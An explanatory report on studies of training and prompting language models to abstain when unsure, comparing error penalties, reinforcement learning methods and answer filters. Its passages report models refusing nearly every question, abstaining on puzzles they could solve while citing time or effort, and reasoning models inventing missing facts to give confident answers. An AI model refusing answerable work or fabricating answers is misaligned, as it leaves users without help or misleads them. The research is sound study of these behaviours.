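The simpler prompt is hard to recommend generally because its effect varies so much between models. GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions under it, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70%, and Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, answered 0.2%. The numbers in a prompt may matter less than its tone. For Gemini and Llama, adding the five principles did more to improve the choice of which answers to withhold than adding the reward for abstaining did.

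For all these figures, the model had to guess even after saying "I don't know". That could have made abstaining easier than it would be in ordinary use, where abstaining means giving no answer.

### Why the results differ

Kalai and colleagues tested recall of facts, while the two studies in which abstention changed least used arithmetic, medicine, science and difficult academic problems. The type of question probably matters. A model that has worked through a problem has an answer and an argument for it, so it may be less likely to abstain than when it can't recall a date. But question type can't fully explain the difference. GPT-5 mini did not respond to a hundredfold increase in the penalty on PopQA, which tests recall, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate rose from 2% to 42% on GPQA, which mostly tests reasoning.

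Newer models are not clearly more responsive to a stated penalty. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini hardly responded in the tests by Wang and colleagues, although they belong to the same generations as two of the models that responded on SimpleQA. Size may explain the difference better, since Kalai and colleagues used each company's large model and Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller ones. However, Mohamadi and colleagues found little response even from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large model. All these models are older than the ones that led the AA-Omniscience rankings in September 2026, which may behave differently.

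A third difference is whether the prompt contains the threshold. A reward for abstaining is itself the threshold, but with a penalty the model has to calculate it, and Wang and colleagues deliberately never gave the model the result. The experiment with boxes suggests that models can do this calculation but seldom do it while answering a question. This fits most of the evidence, including the improvement when a separate call decides whether to answer.

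The evidence conflicts on whether the form of the incentive matters. Zong and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini responded to a reward for abstaining but not to a penalty for errors. Kalai and colleagues tried both forms in a small side experiment and found similar performance. Their penalty prompt may have included the confidence threshold for abstaining, which could explain the difference. When they illustrate a penalty of 1, their example tells the model to abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be correct. A model can follow that instruction without responding to the penalty itself.

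Smaller details of wording could matter too. In the prompt used by Wang and colleagues, the sentence immediately after the payoffs is "Provide your best answer in your own words", which a model could reasonably treat as a request to answer. They kept this sentence when they added the extra instruction about abstaining after it.

Separating these explanations would require giving the same models the same questions and changing only the wording, which none of the five studies does across the whole range of penalties. The most plausible reading is that models are better at following a direct instruction about when to abstain than at working out a threshold from a stated penalty. That would explain why Kalai and colleagues saw more change than the others, but their negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 suggest that even a stated threshold has a limited effect.

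### A possible cause inside the model

Research on the inner workings of smaller models may explain why it is hard to get them to abstain by prompting. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that have no answer, or whose answer is missing from the text supplied. Just before each model produced its first word, they compared its highest score for a word that begins an answer with its highest score for one that begins an abstention. On average, the answer word scored higher for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

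Nguyen and colleagues traced this preference to a small group of components, typically about 5% of the total. Those in earlier layers push towards answering, while others in later layers push towards abstaining, but often too weakly to reverse the decision.

In one experiment, the researchers amplified these components by multiplying their output by a factor called α. This factor is not an error penalty, although it also takes values up to 1,000. Amplifying the components that favour answering eliminated nearly all mistaken abstentions once α reached 10. Amplifying those that favour abstaining left the number of unsupported answers largely unchanged, even at 1,000.

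Prompts seem to have a similarly lopsided effect. Telling GPT-5-mini to guess eliminated nearly all its abstentions on SimpleQA, whereas warning models of large penalties for errors often doesn't make them abstain more. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since the circuit was found in much smaller models, on questions that were unanswerable rather than merely difficult, and was measured before the model had reasoned in words.

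In the same study, a small program trained on the activity of these components was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the model's own preference in choosing whether to answer or abstain, and it made fewer mistaken abstentions. The model therefore contained the information needed for a better decision but did not make full use of it.

### Who would state the threshold?

One objection to open rubrics is that people almost never tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering. A model could adapt perfectly to a stated threshold and still guess recklessly when a question comes without one. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and accept that closed rubrics are closer to real use. They add that a closed test with penalties suited to each question could, unlike an open test, measure whether a model distinguishes more serious errors from less serious ones without being told.

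They reply that a hidden penalty makes the test arbitrary. The harm an error does depends on the user and the situation, so an examiner who picks one penalty for everything may reward a model that answers too often or too rarely for the real stakes. Once the rule is stated, there is a definite right way to behave. They compare models to students, who guess in exams because they know how exams are marked but are more careful elsewhere. They argue that accuracy tests with no stated rule keep models guessing as if they were always taking an exam.

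The reply is convincing as an argument about fair scoring but less so as an answer to the objection, because somebody still has to supply the threshold in daily use. The company that deploys the model could put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that users normally don't see. A medical service could demand 95% confidence, and a quiz app could ask for guesses. But Wang and colleagues put their penalties in the system prompt, and the models hardly responded.

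Open rubrics can also hide the differences users notice most. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini had similar results on SimpleQA when both were told to guess, but o4-mini made far more errors when neither was given instructions. Someone choosing between them for ordinary questions would need the closed-rubric result.

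## What happens when training itself penalises false answers?

Developers can apply the penalty during training instead of stating it in a prompt. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, training with a penalty of 1 usually removed more wrong answers than correct ones. Larger penalties removed far more correct answers, and some produced models that refused every question.

### Teaching by example

Researchers first tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. R-Tuning and *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues), both from 2024, included "I don't know" among the answers to imitate.

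*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested its own version of R-Tuning. The researchers, a different team from the one behind SimpleQA, asked a model each training question 256 times. If all 256 answers were wrong, they trained the model to answer "I don't know" to that question.

How well this training worked depended on the model. On average across four sets of factual questions, it lowered the error rate of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B from 61.4% to 11.3% and its rate of correct answers from 22.7% to 9.8%. The model lost 0.26 correct answers for each error avoided, compared with 0.37 if answers had been deleted at random. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.62, slightly more than the 0.60 it would have lost through random deletion.

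Abstention also spread to questions that the model could answer. After R-Tuning on factual questions, a model abstained on 91% of school arithmetic problems and got 2.4% right, down from 83%. Abstention may not explain the whole loss, because fine-tuning on the ordinary answers alone, without any "I don't know", also cut the score, to 16%. The labels also mark the questions the model couldn't answer before training, so they go out of date as it learns.

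### Why ordinary reinforcement learning discourages abstention

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each question several times without example answers to copy. A checker scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For questions with checkable answers, the score is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

GRPO, a widely used training method, makes an attempt more likely if it scores above the average of the model's attempts at the same question. Suppose a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0. If a model makes eight attempts, of which two are right, four are wrong and two are abstentions, the average score is 0.25, so training makes the wrong answers and the abstentions less likely. If none of the eight is right, every attempt scores 0 and the model learns nothing from that question. Training with this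 reward can therefore directly discourage abstention but never encourage it.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured abstention on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as asked. One question gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks for the dose, but omits the dog's weight. Two models fine-tuned for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the same models without that training. They often made up the missing information, and some gave a definite answer after expressing uncertainty in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but still fail to abstain.

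Those two models learned from other models' written reasoning, so they are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. Kirichenko and colleagues tested its effect more directly with Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They found that the last stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, lowered abstention.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured four models before and after such training on mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of unanswerable word problems before the training and 8% after it. In one of their examples, one number is removed from a set of consecutive whole numbers, and the model must work out which from the average of the rest. The researchers had deleted the detail that the set starts at 1. The trained model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered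 37.

Their remedy was to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and reward the model for declining those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems, but its accuracy on ordinary school arithmetic fell from 90% to 85%. Whether this is a good trade depends on how often people ask unanswerable questions. If one question in ten is unanswerable, the model loses about 0.6 correct answers per error avoided. If it is one in a hundred, the model loses about 6. (Both figures ignore any errors that the model also avoided on answerable questions.)

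The same model went from declining 9% of unanswerable factual questions to declining 99%. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that it had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. However, all the answerable questions in their tests were mathematical, so the model might have declined almost any factual question, answerable or not. The best proportion of unanswerable problems also varied. A smaller model specialised in mathematics barely changed when 10% of the problems were unanswerable and needed 30%. At 50%, the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on answerable problems fell from about 36% to 25%.

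### Reinforced Hesitation

Unanswerable problems teach a model to notice missing information. They don't necessarily teach it to hold back on a question that has an answer it is likely to get wrong. Mohamadi and colleagues, who had found that models barely respond to a penalty in the prompt, used the penalty as the training reward. They call the method Reinforced Hesitation, and it works as follows:

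1. Choose a penalty L and keep it fixed throughout training.
2. Add an instruction to each problem that allows the model to reply "I don't know".
3. Let the model attempt the problem eight times. Score each attempt 1 if it is right, 0 if the model abstains and −L if it is wrong. A reply that the checker can't read also loses points.
4. Make the higher-scoring attempts more likely, and repeat with new problems.

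Each penalty produces a separate model.

This reward can encourage or discourage abstention. If c is the share of attempts that are right and w the share that are wrong, the average score for a question is c − Lw. An abstention scores 0, so it beats the average when c is less than Lw. This happens when the share of answers given that are right, c/(c + w), is below the confidence threshold, L/(1 + L). Training therefore pushes the model towards abstaining on exactly the questions where answering loses points on average.

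With two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, the average score at a penalty of 1 is −0.25, so abstaining becomes more likely. With five right answers, one wrong one and two abstentions, the average is 0.5, so abstaining becomes less likely. Raising the penalty to 10 lowers this second average to −0.63, and abstaining becomes more likely again.

The first test used logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Each puzzle quotes five to seven inhabitants, and the model has to work out which are knights. The models had 1.7 billion parameters. The one trained without a penalty got about 84% of the puzzles right and 15% wrong. Mohamadi and colleagues report that penalties of 1, 2 and 5 reduced errors to below 2%, but their other figures for a penalty of 1, 77.5% right and 19.5% abstentions, leave about 3% wrong. By those figures, the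 model trained with a penalty of 1 gave roughly one fewer correct answer for every two errors it avoided.

At a penalty of 1, the model abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones. A third of the puzzles were hard, so they accounted for about three quarters of the abstentions.

At a penalty of 10, the model's abstention rate on easy puzzles rose to 97% after about 80 of the 312 training steps, then fell to 10% by step 300. At that point it still abstained on more than 95% of the hard puzzles. Early in training, the models often ran out of space before finishing their reasoning, so they were better off abstaining even on easy puzzles. The recovery shows that the model had not lost the ability to solve the easy puzzles, but an experimenter who had stopped at step 80 would have reported a nearly useless model.

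### What the penalty cost in mathematics and medicine

Mohamadi and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The first three columns of results are percentages of all attempts. The last column is the number of correct answers lost for each error avoided, compared with the row above.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Lost per error avoided |
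|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.48 | 11.44 | 0.08 | – |
| 1 | 87.61 | 6.25 | 6.13 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 85.78 | 6.05 | 8.16 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 81.81 | 5.23 | 12.96 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 62.85 | 2.75 | 34.39 | 7.6 |

The first point of penalty removed nearly half the errors and lost less than one correct answer per 100 attempts. Some of the errors it removed were unreadable replies, which count as wrong. Excluding them raises the ratio of correct answers lost to errors removed from 0.17 to 0.23.

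Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 lost about 25 more correct answers per 100 attempts and avoided 3.5 more errors, or 7.1 correct answers lost per error avoided. Over the same range, an ideal model would lose between 1 and 10 correct answers per error avoided, and deleting the penalty-1 model's answers at random would lose 14. The ratios for the steps from 2 to 5 and from 5 to 10 also lie between the penalties at either end of the step. Only the step from 1 to 2 looks wasteful, but its ratio depends on a difference of 0.2 points in errors, which is too small to trust.

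In medicine, even the first point of penalty removed many correct answers. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained without a penalty got half of a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions right and half wrong. At a penalty of 1, it got 31.9% right and 21.9% wrong, losing 0.65 correct answers per error avoided. Going from a penalty of 1 to 2 lowered the results to 15.9% right and 5.2% wrong, a loss of 0.96 correct answers per error avoided. Going from 2 to 5 lowered them to 6.3% right and 0.9% wrong, a loss of 2.3 correct answers per error avoided.

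The medical ratios are close to what the penalties justify, so the models' behaviour was fairly reasonable. They could answer few medical questions reliably enough to risk the penalty. At a penalty of 5, the model answered 7% of the questions and scored 1.6 points per 100. Abstaining that often was sensible under the scoring rule, but few people would want to use a model that answers so rarely.

### Did the models withhold the right answers?

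To check which problems the models avoided, Mohamadi and colleagues gave the same problems to the model trained without a penalty, which almost always answers. On MATH, the model trained with a penalty of 1 usually abstained on 154 of the 2,538 problems. The model without a penalty got 34% of those right, compared with 88% overall. The model trained with a penalty of 10 usually abstained on 878 problems, and the model without a penalty got 75% of those right.

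The model abstained on 878 problems that another model solves with 75% accuracy. Answering them all at that accuracy would have lost points, because a penalty of 10 makes an answer worthwhile only above 91% confidence. But 75% is an average, so the model may still have abstained on some problems it should have answered.

Results on individual logic puzzles confirm that this happens. Mohamadi and colleagues chose five puzzles to illustrate the penalty-10 model's caution. The model trained without a penalty solved two of them 86% and 88% of the time, so abstaining was correct. It solved the other three 98–100% of the time, yet the penalty-10 model abstained on them about 70–80% of the time.

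In one such case, the penalty-10 model reasoned much like the model without a penalty but gave up before reaching the solution, mentioning the time it had spent. The researchers read 44 abstentions, and the stated reason was time or effort in 59% of them and that the problem was too hard in 23%. The prompt may have led the models to give time or effort as a reason, since it told them to abstain if they couldn't reach a clear answer within a length limit.

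### One model for each penalty

A model trained under one penalty may have to work under another. Mohamadi and colleagues therefore scored every MATH model at every penalty. At a penalty of 10, the model trained for it gained 39 points per 100 problems, while the model trained without a penalty lost 20. With no penalty, the first gained 64 and the second 89. The model trained at the matching penalty scored highest at three of the five penalties, and a model trained at an adjacent penalty narrowly beat it at the other two.

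Matching the training penalty to the test penalty made little difference for penalties from 0 to 5. The model trained at a penalty of 1 scored within about 1.3 points of the best model throughout that range, and fell far behind only at a penalty of 10, by 16 points. For mathematics of this kind, a developer who is unsure how serious errors will be could train once at a penalty of 1 and lose little, unless errors turn out to be very serious.

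A single model that adjusts to the penalty stated in the prompt would be more convenient than separate models. The researchers tried to train one by drawing the penalty at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 for each problem and including it in the prompt. The model abstained more at higher penalties, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separate models.

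A model that ignores the stated penalty has the same expected score as if every problem carried the mean penalty of 3.6. When the researchers trained a model at a fixed penalty of 3.6, it did slightly better than the model that was told the penalty for each problem. The latter had apparently learned a single level of caution that worked tolerably well across all penalties, but had learned little about adjusting its caution to each one.

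### Asking again after "I don't know"

A trained model doesn't always abstain on the same problems, because its reasoning varies between attempts. Mohamadi and colleagues recovered some of the lost answers by repeating the question whenever the model abstained and accepting the first answer it gave.

On the logic puzzles, allowing the penalty-1 model up to 64 attempts raised its correct answers from 77.5% to 92.5% and cut its abstentions from 19.5% to 0.5%. Its errors must have risen from about 3% to 7%, so it gained nearly four correct answers for each new error. It still gave more correct answers and made fewer errors than the model trained without a penalty. On MATH, allowing up to 16 attempts raised correct answers from 87.6% to 90.3%, with an average of only 1.4 attempts per problem.

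They also passed each question through a series of models, from the most cautious to the least, until one answered. With all five MATH models, 90.0% of answers were right and 10.0% were wrong. The model trained without a penalty came last and added 1.4 correct answers and 3.1 errors per 100 problems, so including it improves the score only if the penalty is below about 0.46. Without it, the other four models got 88.5% of problems right and 6.9% wrong. At a penalty of 1, they score only 0.3 points more per 100 problems than the model trained with that penalty does alone, which hardly seems worth training and running four models.

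### Three-valued and two-valued rewards on factual questions

*TruthRL* applies the same reward, with a penalty of 1, to factual questions. Wei and colleagues compared it with a two-valued reward that gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. They trained on one set of questions and tested on four, with and without giving the model retrieved documents. The table gives averages over the four sets, in per cent.

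| Model and setting | Correct, two-valued | Wrong, two-valued | Correct, three-valued | Wrong, three-valued | Lost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no documents | 28.6 | 70.6 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no documents | 36.7 | 63.3 | 31.0 | 20.5 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with documents | 47.9 | 50.1 | 37.6 | 14.6 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | 52.2 | 47.7 | 44.4 | 18.8 | 0.27 |

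The two-valued reward produced the highest accuracy in every row and almost eliminated abstention. Treating abstention as neutral avoided three to eight errors for each correct answer lost, whereas deleting the two-valued model's answers at random would have avoided at most two and a half.

Wei and colleagues emphasise a comparison with the untrained model, in which accuracy often rises as errors fall. On questions from the training benchmark, with documents provided, training with the penalty raised Llama's correct answers from 48.8% to 56.6% and cut its wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%. But training also taught the model to answer better, and with the two-valued reward its accuracy rose further, to 60.3%. Compared with that reward, the penalty therefore lowered accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, a loss that the comparison with the untrained model does not show.

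On questions that almost none of the methods could answer, the model trained with the three-valued reward abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong on the rest. The model trained with the two-valued reward answered nearly all of them incorrectly. The abstention learned from the three-valued reward also transferred better than R-Tuning's. After training with this reward on factual questions, a model abstained on only 2.7% of school arithmetic problems and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training.

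They also trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model this way and describe it as comparable to GPT-5. When given documents, the Llama model got about 51% of the questions right and 21% wrong on average, while GPT-5 got about 65% right and 28% wrong. GPT-5 is therefore the better choice unless the penalty for an error is above about 1.9.

### Changing the reward for abstaining

The developer can also keep the penalty at 1 and vary the reward for abstaining, r. As in exam scoring, this moves the confidence threshold just as changing the penalty to (1 + r)/(1 − r) would. If r is negative, abstaining loses points, but fewer than an error does.

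In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried four such rewards on medical exam questions with two small models, IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 4B. Each cell in the last two columns gives the percentages of questions the model answered correctly, answered wrongly and abstained on.

| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent penalty | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen 3 4B |
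|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 0.60 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

From the lowest reward to the highest, Qwen lost 0.43 correct answers for each error it avoided. Granite's abstention rate jumped from 7% to 78% when the reward rose from −0.25 to 0, and at 0.3 it abstained on every question. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but sampling error does not explain a jump this large.

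If each abstention earns 0.3 points, a model that refuses every question scores 30 points per 100 questions. The Granite model trained with an abstention reward of 0 would have scored about 32 under that rule, so Granite could gain little by answering. Qwen scored 50, so it would have lost far more points by refusing everything. A modest reward for abstaining can push a weak model into constant refusal because its answers earn so few points.

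Wei and colleagues made a similar comparison with Llama 3.1 8B. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining gave error rates of 26.9%, 19.4% and 15.8%, and accuracies of about 58%, 57% and 51%. They conclude that a neutral reward is best, but they scored the models by correct answers minus wrong ones, which gives abstentions zero points. The best reward depends on how much an abstention is worth to the user. If each were worth half a point, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would come first, with about 52 points per 100 questions compared with 49 for the model trained with a neutral reward.

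### Why some models end up refusing everything

Refusing every question is sometimes the best policy available. At a penalty of 10, Mohamadi and colleagues' medical model abstained on 99.6% of the exam questions. The most selective of the other models, trained at a penalty of 5, was right in 87% of its answers. It would have scored below zero at a penalty of 10, where breaking even requires 91%.

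On the logic puzzles, by contrast, the model trained at a penalty of 20 stopped answering altogether and scored 0. Training had missed a much better policy, since the model trained at a penalty of 10 scored 56 points per 100 puzzles when 20 points were deducted for each error.

A likely reason one model recovered and the other didn't is that a model can't learn from answers it never gives. If all eight attempts at a problem are abstentions, they all score 0, and training gives the model no signal that answering would have been better. When a model abstains 97% of the time, as the penalty-10 model did on easy puzzles when its abstention peaked, about 22% of problems still get at least one answer in eight attempts. At 99.9% abstention, fewer than 1% do.

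The opposite failure, never abstaining, has the same cause. Before training, Granite abstained on 0.03% of its attempts at MATH problems. Only about one problem in 400 would have had an abstention among its eight attempts, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reinforce. With a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, Granite improved to 66% right and 34% wrong, and never abstained.

Jha and colleagues tried to fix this by fine-tuning the model on examples of abstention before reinforcement learning. In one version, they replaced a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know". After both stages, Granite got 35% of the MATH problems right and 26% wrong. The researchers present this as a success because the untrained model had got 46% right and 54% wrong. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, however, the fine-tuned model lost 31 correct answers and avoided 8 errors for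 every 100 problems, or 3.9 correct answers lost per error avoided. Deleting answers at random would have lost only 1.9 per error. The two runs used slightly different rewards, but the fine-tuned model's reward justified losing only about a third of a correct answer per error.

A version based on R-Tuning, which replaced the answer to every question the model had got wrong with an abstention, did worse. After this first stage, about 60% of the model's replies were abstentions. After reinforcement learning with a neutral reward for abstaining, it abstained on 96% of the MATH problems. Jha and colleagues believe that reinforcement learning couldn't undo the effect of the first stage. They suggest using fewer examples of abstention, perhaps 10–30% of the total depending on the method, but haven't tested this.

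Preparing the model to answer may be more useful than preparing it to abstain. Before applying any penalty, Mohamadi and colleagues briefly trained their medical model with an ordinary reward, mainly to teach it the required format. The share of readable replies rose from 58% to 98%, and accuracy from 33% to 48%. If the penalty had applied from the start, the model would have lost points on about four in ten replies because of their format, and abstaining would have been an easy way to avoid those losses.

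The checker used in training can also lead a model to abstain on almost every question. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers with a simple set of rules, the trained model got practically nothing right, got 3.6% wrong and abstained on the rest. They attribute this to the rules failing to recognise partly correct answers and subtler errors. Rules of this kind often reject a right answer because its wording differs from the reference answer.

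Suppose a checker accepts only a fraction *a* of right answers. An answer that is right with probability *p* then earns the point with probability *ap*, so the model should answer only when *ap* is above the threshold. If *a* itself is below the threshold, the model should refuse even when it is certain. This happens at a penalty of 1 if the checker rejects more than half of right answers, and at a penalty of 10 if it rejects one in ten.

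Mohamadi and colleagues found that their MATH checker rejected some right answers because of notation, such as two ways of typesetting a fraction. For the penalty-1 model, these rejections made up 1.2% of all attempts, or about 1.3% of the right answers. This hardly matters at the penalties they used, but they suggest a penalty of 100 for medical diagnosis, which raises the threshold for answering to 99%. If a checker wrongly rejected 1.3% of right answers to every question, a model trained under that penalty would score best by never answering.

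## Is it better to train the model or to filter its answers?

Training under a penalty fixes how cautious a model is, so a developer who later wants more or less caution has to train another model. With a filter, the model always produces an answer, a separate step estimates the chance that the answer is right, and the user sees the answer only if that estimate is above a threshold, which the developer can change without retraining. Two studies from October 2026 compared these designs on factual questions, and in both the best filter did at least as well as training the model to abstain. In a comparison on mathematics, training did better, mainly when errors carried a high penalty.

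### How a filter works

A filter takes three steps to set up:

1. Obtain a score for each answer, such that right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones.
2. Calibrate the score on held-out questions with known answers. If 70% of the answers with a raw score of about 0.95 turn out to be right, a raw score of 0.95 becomes a confidence of 0.70.
3. Set the threshold t to L/(1 + L) for the chosen penalty L, and replace every answer at or below it with "I don't know".

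Developers can filter answers using several scores. The one that takes the least compute is the average probability that the model gave to the words of its answer. Another, called P(True), comes from showing the model its answer and comparing the probabilities it gives to the words "True" and "False". Semantic entropy is calculated from several answers to the same question, grouped by meaning, and is high when they differ in meaning. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right.

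The penalty doesn't affect the answer or its score, so a developer can use the same filter for every penalty by changing only the threshold. But a filter can only withhold answers, not correct them as training sometimes does.

### Training and filtering on TriviaQA

Terven and colleagues tried both designs on Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. They trained four versions by reinforcement learning, stating a threshold of 0.60, 0.75 or 0.90 with each question. The versions differed in how many attempts the training compared at once (four or eight), whether each question appeared with one threshold or all three, and whether the reward followed the stated threshold or was fixed at 0.75. They trained each version three times with different random seeds.

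Both filters used the original model's answers. One scored them with P(True), calibrated on 500 questions. The other, called the learned selector, was a copy of the model fine-tuned on 8,000 labelled examples from 2,000 questions to judge answers, and then calibrated in the same way.

They tested everything at thresholds (t) of 0.65 and 0.85, neither of which was used in training. These correspond to penalties of about 1.9 and 5.7. The table shows scores averaged over both thresholds and, for the trained models, over the three seeds. Scores are in points per 100 questions, where a correct answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t.

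| Method | Coverage, TriviaQA | Selective risk, TriviaQA | Score, TriviaQA | Score, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the threshold, no training | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.1 | −27.9 |
| Trained, groups of four, one threshold | 27.5% | 28.7% | −0.9 | −3.8 |
| Trained, groups of eight, one threshold | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.1 | −3.6 |
| Trained, groups of eight, three thresholds | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.9 | −2.3 |
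| Trained as above, reward fixed at 0.75 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −2.7 | −7.7 |
| P(True) filter, uncalibrated | 71.0% | 35.7% | −7.5 | −22.9 |
| P(True) filter, calibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | 2.4 | −3.1 |
| Learned selector, calibrated | 30.9% | 14.5% | 4.2 | −1.2 |
| Never answering | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the learned selector released about 26 right answers and 4.5 wrong ones per 100 questions, while the calibrated P(True) filter released about 16 right and 4.6 wrong. The selector scored 1.8 points higher (99% interval 1.0 to 2.6), and it scored higher with all three seeds.

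Nearly all of the selector's extra average coverage came from the higher threshold. At 0.65, both filters answered about 40% of the questions, with a selective risk of 23.0% for P(True) and 16.2% for the selector. At 0.85, P(True) reached the threshold for only two of 2,000 answers, while the selector answered 20.9% of the questions with a selective risk of 11.3%.

Calibration alone accounts for much of the P(True) filter's performance. It raised the score from −7.5 to 2.4 by changing which answers crossed the threshold, without changing their ranking. To check whether the selector had simply benefited from more labelled data, Terven and colleagues recalibrated P(True) on the selector's 8,000 examples, but this made no difference. The selector did better because it ranked answers better. It scored a right answer above a wrong one 85% of the time, compared with 78% for P(True).

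Reinforcement learning worked much better than telling the model the threshold, but none of the four versions matched the calibrated filter's average score on TriviaQA. The differences between the versions were also unreliable. For example, making the reward follow the stated threshold helped with two seeds and hurt with the third, and the 99% intervals for all three planned comparisons included zero.

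Changing the threshold also had little effect on the trained models. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by 2.0 points in the version whose reward depended on the threshold and by 2.2 points in the version whose reward did not. The same change lowered the selector's coverage from 41% to 21%.

One reason may be that the training compares each attempt with other attempts at the same question. If all eight attempts are answers, changing the threshold subtracts the same amount from every reward, and the comparison cancels it out. The threshold affects training only when some attempts are answers and others are abstentions.

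This was a small experiment. Each reinforcement-learning run used 504 questions and 12,096 attempts, after a timing check led the researchers to halve the planned number of questions. The selector learned from all 2,000 training questions, so the two designs did not have equal training. The selector still took less time, about 40 minutes per run compared with two hours for reinforcement learning. The study covers one model and short questions in English, and Terven and colleagues don't claim that reinforcement learning can't teach abstention.

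### When the questions change

Terven and colleagues applied the filters, without recalibrating them, to NQ-Open, a set of factual questions that people typed into Google. Every method scored worse than never answering. At a threshold of 0.65, at least 65% of released answers should be right, but only 54% of the selector's were. At a threshold of 0.85, 66% of its released answers were right, still short of the 85% required.

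The selector could still rank answers on NQ-Open, where a right answer outscored a wrong one 79% of the time. P(True) ranked answers about as well on TriviaQA, and its filter scored above zero there. But the selector's calibration failed, because a score that meant an 85% chance of being right on TriviaQA meant a lower chance on NQ-Open. Recalibrating on a few hundred NQ-Open questions would probably have helped, but a developer can't do that for kinds of question nobody anticipated.

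Some of these apparent errors were in fact correct answers. The automatic grader accepted only answers that matched a reference after minor clean-up. One person, with labels suggested by ChatGPT, reviewed 150 responses from both datasets and judged 40 of the 62 that the grader had marked wrong to be right. The sample was not representative, so this doesn't give an overall rate of grading mistakes. With the corrections, the selector's score on NQ-Open rises from −1.2 to −0.4, with a 95% interval of −1.5 to 0.6. The evidence that the selector does worse than never answering is therefore weak, though nothing shows that it does better.

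### Comparing methods at the same coverage

A single score can't separate better decisions from more abstention, so Zhang and colleagues use the risk–coverage curve. It plots the selective risk at each level of coverage as the filter lowers its threshold, releasing its most confident answers first. The area under the curve is the average selective risk across all levels of coverage, and lower is better. For the calibrated model answering 100 questions in the opening example, the risk rises from 5% at 40% coverage to 13% at 60% and 38% at 100%, and the area is about 0.14. Withholding answers at random gives a flat line at 38% and an area of 0.38.

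A model trained to abstain produces a single point instead of a curve. Zhang and colleagues therefore adjusted each filter until it answered the same share of questions as the trained model, and compared the selective risks. They also split the risk into parts. If c is coverage and r₀ the error rate when the original model answers everything, then

selective risk = r₀/c − A − D(1 − c)/c.

A is the number of errors that training corrected minus the number it introduced, divided by the number of questions answered. D is the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong. In the example at 60% coverage, r₀ is 0.38, A is 0 and D is 0.75, which gives 0.63 − 0.50, or 13%.

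They applied this to TruthRL, the method with the three-valued reward, using three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. On average, the original models had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions on which the trained models abstained. For a filter using semantic entropy, which required no training, the figure was 84.6%. TruthRL still had a lower selective risk, 26.9% compared with 31.3%, because its training had also improved the answers, not because it was better at choosing when to abstain.

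This suggested training a model only for accuracy and then filtering its answers. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, then filtered its answers with a probe. The table shows average selective risks in per cent, with each row measured at the trained method's own coverage. UCPO is a recent method that adjusts the reward for abstaining during training.

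| Method trained to abstain | Trained model | Original model with probe | Accuracy-trained model with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 24.8 | 20.9 |
| TruthRL, abstaining earns −0.5 | 27.3 | 31.2 | 25.9 |
| TruthRL, abstaining earns 0 | 26.9 | 31.5 | 26.0 |
| TruthRL, abstaining earns 0.5 | 28.1 | 31.5 | 26.0 |
| UCPO | 32.0 | 26.1 | 22.6 |

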